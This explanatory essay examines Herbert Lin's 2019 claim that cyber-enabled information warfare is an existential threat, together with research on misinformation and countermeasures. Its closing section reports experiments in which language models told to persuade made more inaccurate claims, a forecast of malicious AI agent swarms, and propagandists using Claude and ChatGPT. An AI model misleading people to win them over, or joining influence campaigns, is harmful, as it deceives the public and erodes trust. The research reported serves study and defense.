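# Herbert Lin's 2019 argument that cyber-enabled information warfare is an existential threat

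## Lin's 2019 article, its origins and its reception

In June 2019 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that keeps the Doomsday Clock, published "The existential threat from cyber-enabled information warfare". Lin (2019) argued in it that corrupted information belongs with nuclear weapons and climate change among the gravest dangers to humanity. He reasoned in the abstract that it multiplies the other two dangers, and that information warfare has also become "an existential threat in its own right". It could bring about what he called a global information dystopia, in which logic, truth and reality are no longer the basis of public life. He described this outcome as a possibility and gave no date or probability for it in the abstract.

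Herbert Lin trained as a physicist and studies cyber policy at Stanford University, at its Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) and at the Hoover Institution. He worked on defense policy for the House Armed Services Committee from 1986 to 1990. By 2018, when CISAC announced his Stanford talk in *Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and the End of the Enlightenment*, he sat on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board, the panel that sets the Doomsday Clock.

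### What counts as cyber-enabled information warfare

Lin gave his most careful definition of information warfare two years after the article, in written testimony to a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. Lin (2021) defined it as "activities designed to convey to a target audience" material chosen for its potential to influence "emotions, motives, objective reasoning, attitudes, understanding, beliefs, or behavior" to the perpetrator's advantage. The audience may be one person or a nation. Information warfare is cyber-enabled when it "makes substantial use of modern information technologies", and his examples were social media, search engines, artificial intelligence and the internet, along with older communications media.

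This definition includes true information as well as false. A genuine email that a foreign intelligence service steals and releases at a damaging moment would qualify, so the concept is broader than disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread on purpose. But it is narrower than the problem Lin describes, because it requires a perpetrator whose interests the message serves, and so excludes rumors that spread with nobody behind them.

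Lin himself was uneasy about the word "warfare". He told the subcommittee that such activity does not count as war under the laws of war or the United Nations Charter, and he thought "adversarial psychological Internet-based manipulation" a better description. He also worried that the word would lead people to expect a defense from the Pentagon, which he believed could protect its own personnel and their families but not the general public.

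### From a military puzzle to a threat to civilization

The idea began as a problem in military strategy. *On Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Information Operations* (Lin and Kerr, 2017), a draft first posted in August 2017, starts from the observation that the United States has no equal in conventional military power, so its adversaries look for other ways to fight. Jaclyn Kerr was then a research fellow who studied internet policy in non-democratic states. She and Lin thought that American capabilities match anyone's in attacks on computer networks, but that liberal democracies are especially vulnerable to manipulation of what their people believe and not especially good at using it themselves. Modern communications help the attacker because messages travel fast and across borders, senders can stay anonymous, and almost anyone can publish at almost no cost. In the abstract, which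 they revised in May 2019, they saw some promise of "modest but valuable" defensive effects but "no good solutions" on a large scale for free societies.

Lin's early label for cyber-enabled information warfare was "information/influence warfare and manipulation". CISAC's *Greatest cyber threat to democracies in ‘brain space'*, a news item about the draft, reports that he placed the battlefield in people's perceptions. In his account, side A wins when side B's political goals have come to match A's and B is "openly willing", without having surrendered or lost the means to resist. A country could therefore lose without noticing, and so never decide to defend itself. Lin added that democracies are more exposed because they rely on an informed populace that argues its way toward the truth. A state such as North Korea, with little internet infrastructure and tight control over expression, offers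 far less to attack.

By February 2018 Lin was warning of greater harm. According to the CISAC notice of his Stanford talk, if better defenses do not appear, free societies will stop basing their public discussion on reason and fact, and Lin thought it fair to call that "the end of the Enlightenment". The Enlightenment here means the eighteenth-century ideal that reason and evidence should settle public questions. Lin also gave a talk with the same title at the Australian National University in Canberra. At this stage he was still writing about what free and democratic societies might lose, not about humanity as a whole.

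Lin's argument originated with the Doomsday Clock, the symbolic clock the Bulletin has used since 1947 to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. On January 24, 2019, the Bulletin kept the clock at two minutes to midnight and cited information warfare prominently among its reasons, in a statement to which Lin contributed. The Air Force Times reported that the Bulletin ranked the danger above a "cyber Armageddon" of blackouts and financial collapse, because information warfare erodes "the trust and cohesion on which civilized societies rely". The Bulletin also called for international talks to discourage the practice. In *The collapse of the information ecosystem poses profound risks for humanity*, the journalist Lydia Polgreen (2019) quoted another phrase from the statement, "the intentional corruption of the information ecosystem on which modern civilization depends". The information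 ecosystem is the people, media, platforms and institutions through which a society produces, spreads and checks what it knows.

Five months later, Lin opened his abstract with nearly the same words but went further, writing that corruption of the information ecosystem is "not just a multiplier" of the nuclear and climate threats. The words "not just" suggest that he expected readers of the Bulletin to accept the multiplier claim already, so he only had to argue that the corruption was more than a multiplier.

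### The argument in steps

The best available sources for the article's reasoning are its abstract, a passage that a trade journalist quoted, Lin's later testimony, and the fullest press summary, *The Fake News Atom Bomb*, from GZERO Media, an outlet that covers world politics. Together, they give six premises.

1. Civilization depends on reliable information. In the passage from the article that Mitchell (2021), in *Stanford’s Lin says new Aspen disinformation commission will wrestle with*, reproduced, Lin wrote that "prosperity and advancement" rest on people getting trustworthy information when and where they need it. He compared the place of information in human life to that of DNA in evolution.

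2. Democratic government assumes a working marketplace of ideas, in which good ideas push out bad ones through open debate. In the testimony Lin drew this from American constitutional law, and especially from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for false speech is more speech, provided there is time for full discussion.

3. Modern technology has taken much of that time away. GZERO Media quoted the article on how the growing volume and speed of information have made "a louder and more chaotic information environment", one that favors fast, angry and intuitive reactions over reflection. The testimony backs this with psychologists' distinction between System 1, fast and intuitive thinking, and System 2, slow and deliberate thinking.

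4. Companies that live on advertising have a commercial reason to feed those quick reactions. They earn more the longer people stay, Lin testified, and they hold people longest with content fitted to each user's habits. If some users drift toward political extremes, that is a side effect of the business.

5. Hostile states can exploit these conditions cheaply, and open societies struggle to stop them. This is the asymmetry of the 2017 draft. In 2021 Lin added that foreign and domestic sources have become hard to tell apart, so that any action against Russian messages will also hit Americans whose speech the Constitution protects.

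6. People who regularly take in false information lose confidence in the institutions that govern them, and in the vital information those institutions provide. This step comes from the GZERO Media summary.

The argument then reaches two conclusions. One is that information warfare acts as a multiplier, because corrupted information makes other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. GZERO Media reported three ways this can happen: targeted disinformation can make wars more likely (readers are asked to imagine Facebook and Twitter during the Cuban Missile Crisis), set off health crises by undermining trust in prevention and treatment, and worsen the effects of climate change by portraying it as a hoax. The other conclusion is that information warfare is a threat in its own right, even without war or climate change, because if its use keeps growing, it could shatter the foundations of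 self-government and let "anti-Enlightenment values undermine civilization as we know it" around the world.

The multiplier conclusion follows fairly easily from the premises, at least logically. Nuclear war and climate change are already grave threats, so disinformation only has to shift the odds or slow the response. The "in its own right" conclusion requires much more. Distrust of institutions would have to deepen until people share no common reality at all, and that condition would have to undermine civilization globally, not just make government worse.

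Lin's premises give the least support to the word "globally." From 2017 onward, his strategic case rests on open societies being much more exposed than closed ones, and he told Congress that authoritarian governments already have a great deal of control over the information inside their borders. One could repair the argument by saying that such countries have no free public reasoning to lose, so the fall of the democracies would complete the dystopia. But that dystopia would be the worldwide defeat of democracy, which would be terrible but still fall short of what researchers usually mean by an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

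The first two sentences of the abstract also make claims about different things. The multiplier claim is about "corruption of the information ecosystem", a condition that could have many causes, including the ordinary business of the platforms. The "in its own right" claim is about "cyber-enabled information warfare", which requires an attacker. Evidence that public information is in a bad state therefore supports the multiplier claim whatever the cause, but it supports the other claim, as Lin worded it, only to the extent that hostile campaigns are responsible.

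It is unclear how likely Lin thought the dystopia was. On the Bulletin's page, he wrote of "the possibility" of a global information dystopia. Stanford's page for the article, *The Existential Threat From Cyber-enabled Information Warfare*, has "the realistic possibility" in an otherwise almost identical text. Neither version includes a numerical estimate, and the two phrases are compatible with very different levels of alarm.

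### The technologies Lin named, and the place of AI

GZERO Media's summary lists the developments that worried Lin in 2019. Search engines return results based mainly on popularity rather than accuracy. Echo chambers and media bubbles reinforce what people already believe. Propagandists can mine personal data on a large scale to find the people most susceptible to a given falsehood, and fast networks carry it to them. The list ends with computer-generated voices and manipulated images that are almost indistinguishable from real ones.

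That last item is the closest the summary comes to AI. It covers what people now call deepfakes, realistic recordings that AI makes or alters to show something that did not happen. Lin's abstract and keywords do not include the term "artificial intelligence", although the Bulletin filed the article under that topic among others. In the 2021 testimony, AI appears once, as one of four examples of modern information technology, and Lin does not return to it. The list has no entry for software that writes persuasive text, which large language models have since made easy to produce. His argument therefore did not depend on AI. Its premises rely on social media, search engines and advertising, and later advances in AI strengthen or weaken existing steps in the argument.

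### Reception

GZERO Media called Lin's claim startling and summarized it with some sympathy, but added that people do not always seek the truth and often believe what they want to believe, which creates demand for false information. Lin had proposed better ways to detect hostile campaigns, help people resist them, and disrupt or expose them. GZERO replied that teaching people to recognize fake news is a different task from persuading them to care about the difference between fact and fiction.

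Lin accepted the psychological point. GZERO noted that his article admits it, and his testimony describes how people reject information that threatens their group's shared picture of the world, whether or not it is true. But the admission complicates his argument by making the foreign adversary less important. Where demand for a falsehood is strong, somebody at home will supply it, and cutting off the foreign supplier changes little. Evidence that Lin gave Congress suggests the same. He cited a count by the Soufan Center, a research organization, in which about 20 percent of Facebook posts on the QAnon conspiracy theory in 2020 and early 2021 originated outside the United States. Lin used the count to show how foreign and domestic sources mix, but it also means that roughly four in five posts had no recorded foreign origin.

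The article drew renewed attention in 2021. In March Lin joined the Aspen Institute's Commission on Information Disorder, and he told Mitchell that defending against the problem had more to do with minds than machines, and that "there's no downloadable patch for the human mind". Asked what the government could do, he answered "Not very much", largely because of free-speech protections.

On April 30, Lin presented the argument to the House subcommittee, citing the 2019 article and submitting it for the record. The article had described a threat to civilization around the world, but his claim was now narrower. He said that perpetual "civil war and political extremism" in the information sphere poses an existential threat to "American civilization and democracy" at least as great as that of any military danger. He may have narrowed the wording because he was addressing an American committee,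 but his premises about open societies also support the narrower claim better.

That was the version that drew attention. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Congressional testimony* (2021), a report on the hearing, described the danger as a threat to US society and democracy. The historian Heather Cox Richardson opened her newsletter that day with Lin's warning and applied it to Rudy Giuliani's efforts, as President Trump's lawyer, to have Ukraine announce an investigation of the Bidens. In her account, the announcement alone would have served the purpose, whether or not there was an investigation. She took from Lin the point that the damage is the same whether foreign and American actors work together or merely in parallel. But she focused mainly on American politicians and gave the hostile foreign power only a minor role.

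The Bulletin's later position is closer to the multiplier claim. In its January 2020 Clock statement, the board criticized leaders who dismiss unwelcome facts as fake news and warned that deepfakes would make it harder for citizens and officials to separate truth from fiction. It feared mostly that such deception would worsen other dangers, by causing misunderstandings or provocations that could lead to war and public confusion that leads to inaction on serious problems. The board called agreement on facts essential to democracy, but in these paragraphs it did not describe the loss of that agreement as an existential threat by itself. The 2019 statement, published before Lin's article, had come closer to doing so in its line about trust and cohesion. Lin sat on the board and contributed to the 2019 text, so neither statement shows that his argument had persuaded outsiders.

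Research on existential risk has distinguished the claim that information threats worsen other dangers from the claim that they are an existential risk in themselves. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats damage to the information ecosystem as a threat to humanity's ability to make collective decisions. This makes the damage a "mediating risk factor" for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, whose severity depends partly on how the public acts. The paper notes that "some scholars" go further and see an existential risk in the information threats alone, in the form of a dystopia "where truth ceases to carry meaning". This view closely matches Lin's "in its own right" conclusion, but the paper attributes it to others and argues for the multiplier effect itself.

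## How information warfare is meant to weaken public reasoning

Both of Lin's conclusions depend on one mechanism, by which modern media and hostile states together make a public worse at reasoning. Lin explained it step by step to Congress in 2021, and researchers have tested several of the steps separately.

Justice Brandeis required time for discussion, which Lin thought technology had taken away. People must come across ideas before they can compare them, and they can now take in only a small fraction of the information relevant to a question. Under that pressure, they settle for the first answer that seems good enough and rely on System 1 thinking, which works well for everyday purposes but poorly for complicated inferences. Lin stressed that educated and intelligent people do this too.

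When people reject a fact because it threatens their group's picture of the world, they engage in what psychologists call motivated reasoning. Unlike hasty thinking, this can take effort, since people search their memories for reasons to keep the belief they want. More time for discussion would help people who judge too quickly, but it might do little to change beliefs held out of group loyalty.

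Social media platforms have a commercial reason to hold people's attention. Lin testified that software can infer someone's political attitudes from a record of "likes" more accurately than friends or even a spouse can. A platform can therefore tailor content to each user's intuitive habits, including an appetite for novelty. Adversaries only need to supply the kind of material that platforms already promote.

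### The Antifa story

Lin illustrated the last link with a false story about the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The story can be followed through the earlier links too. That day, Rush Limbaugh's radio show cited a claim by Michael Brown, a former director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, that supporters of Antifa, a loose movement of militant anti-fascists, were breaching security at the Capitol. Six days later, Russian outlets ran a similar story based on the word of a single American blogger. Both Limbaugh's show and the Russian outlets attributed the claim to someone else and offered no evidence. By late April, Lin still knew of no evidence for it, yet it had become prominent in parts of the American public.

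The first links fit well, because the claim went out the same day, before anyone could have investigated it, and gave Trump's supporters a version of events in which their own side was innocent. The later links fit less well. Lin named a talk-radio show and Russian news media as the outlets that spread the claim, and he gave no figures on what advertising-funded platforms contributed. The American broadcast also came before the Russian ones, so Russian media were repeating a story that Americans had already begun to tell each other and that would probably have spread without Russian coverage.

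### Does deliberate thought run out?

Lin said in his testimony that people can "use up" the resources they need for deliberate decisions, a claim that goes further than the rest of the psychology he presented. He cited a 1984 textbook, but the claim closely resembles ego depletion, a 1998 theory that self-control draws on a limited store, so effort on one task leaves less for the next.

The theory looks less secure than it once did. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recalled that when they pooled published experiments, people who had exerted themselves did worse by about six-tenths of a standard deviation (d = 0.62). When other researchers corrected for the tendency of small studies to overestimate effects, the effect fell close to zero. A joint project by 23 laboratories, with 2,141 participants, also failed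 to reproduce it. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the tiring task in that project had only one of the three features that made the original task demanding.

Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to meet such objections by asking specialists which tasks best represented the theory. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people. Some participants crossed out letters under easy or hard rules, then worked on puzzles that had no solution. Others wrote a story, with or without awkward restrictions, then answered estimation questions that reward careful thought, a task closer to what worried Lin. The effect was d = 0.06 and not statistically significant, and the data were four times more likely under no effect than under the modest effect the theory's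 supporters expected. When the team included the 30 percent of participants it had excluded, the effect was significant but still tiny, at d = 0.08.

The theory still has defenders. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argued that the test did not settle whether the effect exists. A later review, *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), maintains that longer and stronger tasks do produce the effect, and revises the theory to say that people conserve a resource before it runs out.

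Lin's argument requires only that attention be scarce at any given moment. It does not depend on the stronger claim that an hour of careful reading leaves someone unable to think. *The Dark Side of Information Proliferation*, a review of research on limited attention, argues that when there is more information than people can process, the information they take in is disproportionately negative, social and consistent with what they already believe. On this account, even balanced information can divide people. This supports Lin's picture of haste and group loyalty, but the effect can occur without an attacker or lies.

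### Why false news spreads

Lin relied on Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018) for evidence of people's appetite for novelty. The study traced stories that six fact-checking organizations had investigated. About 3 million people spread these stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, in about 126,000 cascades, or unbroken chains of retweets. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. False stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers controlled for the sender's followers, activity and time on Twitter. False political news spread further than any other kind.

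Bots did not explain the gap in spread between false and true stories, because they sped up both about equally. Influential users did not explain it either, since the people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers than those who spread truths. The researchers compared rumors with what a sample of users had seen in the previous 60 days. False rumors were more novel than true ones, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Vosoughi and his coauthors were careful not to claim that novelty caused the retweeting.

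Vosoughi and colleagues sampled only rumors that somebody had thought worth checking, so their findings don't cover routine news reports that nobody disputed. They got nearly identical results when three students investigated 13,240 further cascades that no fact-checker had covered, but those were rumors too. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumors on Facebook had found that true and false ones spread to similar depths and that true ones collected more shares each. Vosoughi and colleagues considered that study too small and too early to be decisive.

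The finding supports Lin's claims about human psychology more than his claims about hostile states. It attributes the spread of stories to ordinary users' choices, and the researchers made no claim about the intentions of whoever started a story. It also compares one story with another, and doesn't measure how much false news people see or whether they believe it.

### Who sees false content, and what changes

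The best test of a foreign campaign comes from the 2016 presidential election, when the Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts in each person's feed. The users answered in April 2016 and again just before the vote.

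In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent was exposed to about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. That average overstates the typical respondent's exposure, which was zero, because 1 percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the total. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the messages went mainly to people who already favored Trump.

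The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their votes. The estimated shift in the vote was 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 percent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 toward him. The data were observational, and people may not have read the posts in their feeds. The study also did not cover other platforms or the theft and release of Democratic emails, which counts as information warfare under Lin's definition and may have mattered more.

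Budak, Nyhan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reviewed the wider research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024). Around the 2016 election, 490 untrustworthy websites received 5.9 percent of Americans' visits to news sites. When television is included, fake news sites make up about 0.1 percent of the media Americans consume. By Facebook's much-quoted figure, the Internet Research Agency reached 126 million Americans, but its material made up 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

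The review also weakens the part of Lin's argument about platforms. In one experiment, researchers moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. The ranked feed had shown people more from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did, as Lin would expect, but less from untrustworthy ones. On YouTube, viewers of extremist channels often subscribed to them or followed links from other sites, and only 0.4 percent of YouTube's recommendations led to such channels. Budak and her coauthors concluded that audience demand matters more than algorithms, which is close to the objection GZERO Media raised in 2019. Budak's team acknowledged that the problem may have been worse before the platforms responded to criticism, as YouTube did in 2019.

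False and extreme material can do serious harm even when average exposure is low. Few people consume it heavily, but a riot requires far fewer people than an election victory. Politicians and television news also spread falsehoods to much larger audiences than the original posts reach. Even incidental exposure may affect beliefs, as it led people to believe false statements in the experiments in *Illusory implications*. However, Budak and colleagues pointed out that effects on attitudes tend to fade quickly, so they are less likely to build up in someone who sees such material only occasionally.

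### Slow damage to trust

Lin could reply that these studies don't test his gravest warning, which was about effects "in the long run". An eight-month study of one campaign cannot show what many campaigns do to trust over decades.

Eady and colleagues suggested that Russia's campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Doubts about whether Trump's 2016 victory was legitimate fed mistrust of the electoral system, and that mistrust may have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. Budak and her coauthors conceded that the mere availability of misinformation could reduce public trust, especially when people exaggerate its scale. Americans estimate that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation, many times the share researchers find.

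Small campaigns can most plausibly do large damage when people believe that others are being fooled. This mechanism differs from Lin's, and it does not require anyone to believe a Russian post or even see one. Most who believe this hear it from journalists, politicians and experts, so warnings as strong as Lin's could add to the harm he feared.

Direct evidence of cumulative damage is thin and mixed. When researchers had Americans stop using Facebook, disagreement over issues fell, but hostility between the parties did not measurably change. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who stopped using it came to think less well of members of other groups. Budak and her coauthors doubted that anyone can establish the total effect of social media, or of television, on a society. Lin's theory is even harder to test, because he wrote in 2018 that a successful campaign is likely to be invisible. If success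 leaves no visible effects, null results cannot count for or against the theory.

Most of this research also comes from the United States and Western Europe. The effects could be larger where reliable news is scarce and platforms do less. Of the hours Facebook spent in 2020 finding, labeling and removing false or misleading content, only 13 percent went to countries other than the United States. Better evidence may come slowly because platforms have cut back the data they share with researchers, particularly in poorer countries, according to *Misinformed about misinformation*.

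### Lin's countermeasures

In *Developing Responses to Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Influence Operations*, Lin (2018) called the lack of remedies the weakest part of his earlier work with Kerr. He sorted the options into detection, defense and offensive responses, and had doubts about all three.

A government can look for a campaign by asking who stands to gain, watching for sudden swarms of automated accounts, and noticing attacks on institutions such as universities and professional news media. None of these signs is conclusive, so intelligence analysts must use judgment, and any finding becomes political. Lin recalled that in September 2016 the Obama administration had concluded that Russia was helping Trump, but some officials feared that announcing it without Republican support would look like using intelligence for partisan ends.

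One way to help people resist a false claim is inoculation, which means warning them about the claim and refuting it before they encounter it. Corrections come too late for many readers because first impressions tend to persist. Schools can teach critical reading, but this depends on people being willing to do extra mental work, which those who react intuitively avoid. Lin thought it would help only those "not yet too far gone". Techniques for overcoming bias often had weak effects or needed long one-on-one conversations. Platforms could target the supply of false claims by cutting off advertising money for fake news sites, limiting automated accounts and disclosing who paid for political advertisements.

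Offensive responses include sanctions on the people who run information campaigns, and deception in return. Before the French election of 2017, Emmanuel Macron's team said it had planted false material in email accounts it expected hackers to break into, which cast doubt on everything the hackers later released. Lin was uneasy about the US government using deception, but he told Congress in 2021 that he wondered whether relying only on slow-moving truths put the country at a disadvantage. He also warned that offensive operations would not protect the American public and would be hindered by authoritarian governments' control over information at home.

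### Who is allowed to act

Suppressing the Antifa story would be the most direct defense, but Lin testified that any domestic action to do so would violate the First Amendment, even though the story was false.

A Pentagon directive forbids information operations meant to manipulate audiences or opinions in the United States, and Lin thought it seemed to bar even efforts to shield Americans from foreign campaigns. Whyte (2020), in *Protectors without Prerogative*, described a similar obstacle in most democracies, where the law separates the armed forces from police and civilian agencies. Lin thought military culture was a problem too. Two days before the hearing, he searched the federal jobs site for "cyber command" and found 87 listings, none of which asked for expertise in psychology. Given these limits, his proposals were modest. He wanted the Pentagon to train service members to recognize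 hostile campaigns, teach them what their oath to defend the Constitution means in practice, and support civics education. For operations abroad, he wanted a standing unit that combined Cyber Command's technical skills with Special Operations Command's psychological expertise.

That left most of the work to private companies, and Lin hoped the Aspen Institute's commission would find ways to encourage them to do it. Its co-chairs were the journalist Katie Couric, the government's former top cybersecurity official Christopher Krebs, and Rashad Robinson, who led the civil rights group Color of Change. Lin told Mitchell that the key was how to get companies to do the right thing, and he also asked, "what is the right thing?"

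The federal government had an office for countering foreign propaganda abroad, the State Department's Global Engagement Center. It began in 2016 to counter terrorist messaging, and Lin noted that its budget had risen from $5 million to $80 million a year. It closed in December 2024 after Congress declined to extend its mandate, and the department replaced it with a lower-profile office, Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office in April 2025, accusing it of censorship and waste, as KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation* reported. All 40 staff went on paid leave, and the department had dismissed about 80 contractors the month before, according to The Independent's *Trump admin closes State Department office battling foreign disinformation*.

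Supporters of the closure defended it on free-speech grounds. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025), Brian Mast called the original center "an un-American assault on free speech". Issue One, a political reform group, replied that the decision removed protection against foreign interference and that both parties had helped establish the center. The dispute supports Lin's point about blurred sources, because an office that tracks foreign claims will keep finding Americans who make the same ones. In 2026 a newsletter writer at Lawfare lamented that the State Department no longer had an office to coordinate its responses to foreign propaganda.

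## What AI has added to disinformation since 2019

Lin built his case on social media, search engines and advertising, but others writing in 2019 gave AI a much larger role. Mazarr, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *The Emerging Risk of Virtual Societal Warfare*, a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon, wrote that democracies had "only glimpsed the tip of the iceberg" of hostile manipulation. They expected attackers to personalize their messages, discredit the institutions that can tell true information from false, and fabricate so much plausible video and audio that people would lose confidence in a shared reality. They also expected attackers to corrupt the databases and algorithms that companies and governments run on. One of their three scenarios for the coming decade, "The Death of Reality", was set in 2025.

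RAND's list of techniques includes chatbots only as targets for sabotage, in which an attacker might insert commands that make them inefficient or upsetting to use. It does not include chatbots that argue with voters, although later experiments found AI more persuasive in conversation than in a written message.

Experiments and investigations can show what AI can do and what people use it for, but neither establishes that AI has changed public opinion.

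### Persuasion by conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 large language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues.

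In the average condition, a persuasive conversation moved opinion 9.4 points more than having none. Talking with the model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word AI-written message. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

Personalization mattered much less than RAND had expected. Giving the models information about each participant so they could tailor their arguments added only 0.43 points. But Lin worried more that propagandists would use personal data to find the people most susceptible to a falsehood, and the experiments did not test this.

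Training mattered more. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift opinion most, and sent participants that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. A group with modest resources could therefore build a strong persuader without relying on a company that might refuse to help.

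Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts, or with statements that looked like facts. Telling a model to rely on information and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, but it also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62 percent of the most persuasive GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system tuned for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

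The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. In this setting, someone indifferent to the truth would not persuade more people by telling a model to lie, but would also have no reason to stop it from making false claims.

AI can also persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position being defended, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the various groups of human persuaders.

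Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage over them therefore came from how much it could write, since it argued no better word for word.

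This fits only part of Lin's account. He thought manipulation worked through haste and intuition, whereas these participants spent several minutes reading arguments about policy. But no reader can check 22 factual claims during a short conversation, so the scarcity of attention that Lin described may still explain why making many claims is persuasive. The participants were also paid, and Hackenburg and his coauthors doubted that many people would otherwise choose to sit through such conversations.

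### The forecast of AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) forecast a threat from malicious swarms, which they defined as sets of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a common goal while varying what they write. One operator could run thousands of these agents, which adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

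Such a swarm could sway people without arguing with them, because people judge what is normal or true partly by what those around them appear to think. A crowd's judgment is reliable only when its members judge independently. Agents that spent months in many separate communities could make a fringe position look like common sense. They could also harass a journalist or politician with abuse that seemed spontaneous, until the target withdrew from public life.

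Schroeder and his coauthors attributed the weak results of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign partly to the cost and slowness of human labor, constraints that AI would remove. But cheaper posts alone would not have reached beyond the campaign's small, already sympathetic audience. The swarm forecast holds only if AI agents can win acceptance in communities that ignored the earlier accounts.

The paper describes its accounts of how harm could arise as "conditional claims" and says that a move to smaller communities and verified news outlets could limit that harm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) discusses the risks for Africa.

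### What propagandists have used AI for

The clearest change AI has made to disinformation so far is to increase its volume. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) examined a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. The site produced more disinformation afterwards, and in a survey experiment the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones.

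In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency needed about 400 people to publish almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. More recently, LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used one account with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to supply about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles drew little visible response.

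That case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes nine influence operations. OpenAI has published similar investigations, including *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026). Both companies use the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means that content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean that it spread more widely.

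| Operation | Main uses of AI | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio operation, Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts, forged documents | Four | Anthropic |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, false personas, posts in several languages | Three | Anthropic |
| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Briefings, testimony for the United Nations, files on critics | Three | Anthropic |
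| Fake news favoring Bangladesh's Awami League | Headlines, stories, image prompts | Three | Anthropic |
| Russian promotion of a fake think tank | Social media posts and replies | Low Three | OpenAI |
| LKM Company's news sites | Original and rewritten articles | Two | Anthropic |
| Commercial election platform, Malaysia | Voter targeting, about 1,000 fake accounts | Two | Anthropic |
| Campaign aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonating an activist, profiling Iranians | Two | Anthropic |
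| Pro-government posts, Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | One | Anthropic |
| Chinese "Tech and Tariffs" campaign | Short comments and cartoons | One | OpenAI |

In the operation with the highest rating, Russian operatives in the Central African Republic broadcast every day on Radio Lengo Songo, which the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, had created in 2017. Anthropic also found people using Claude to write for the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, which already had audiences. In these cases AI replaced editorial staff, but the operations still relied on older media to reach people.

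AI can play only a modest role in a disinformation campaign, as it did in the case of the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank. The institute's website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere online. They used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. Most of these posts got few views, although associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

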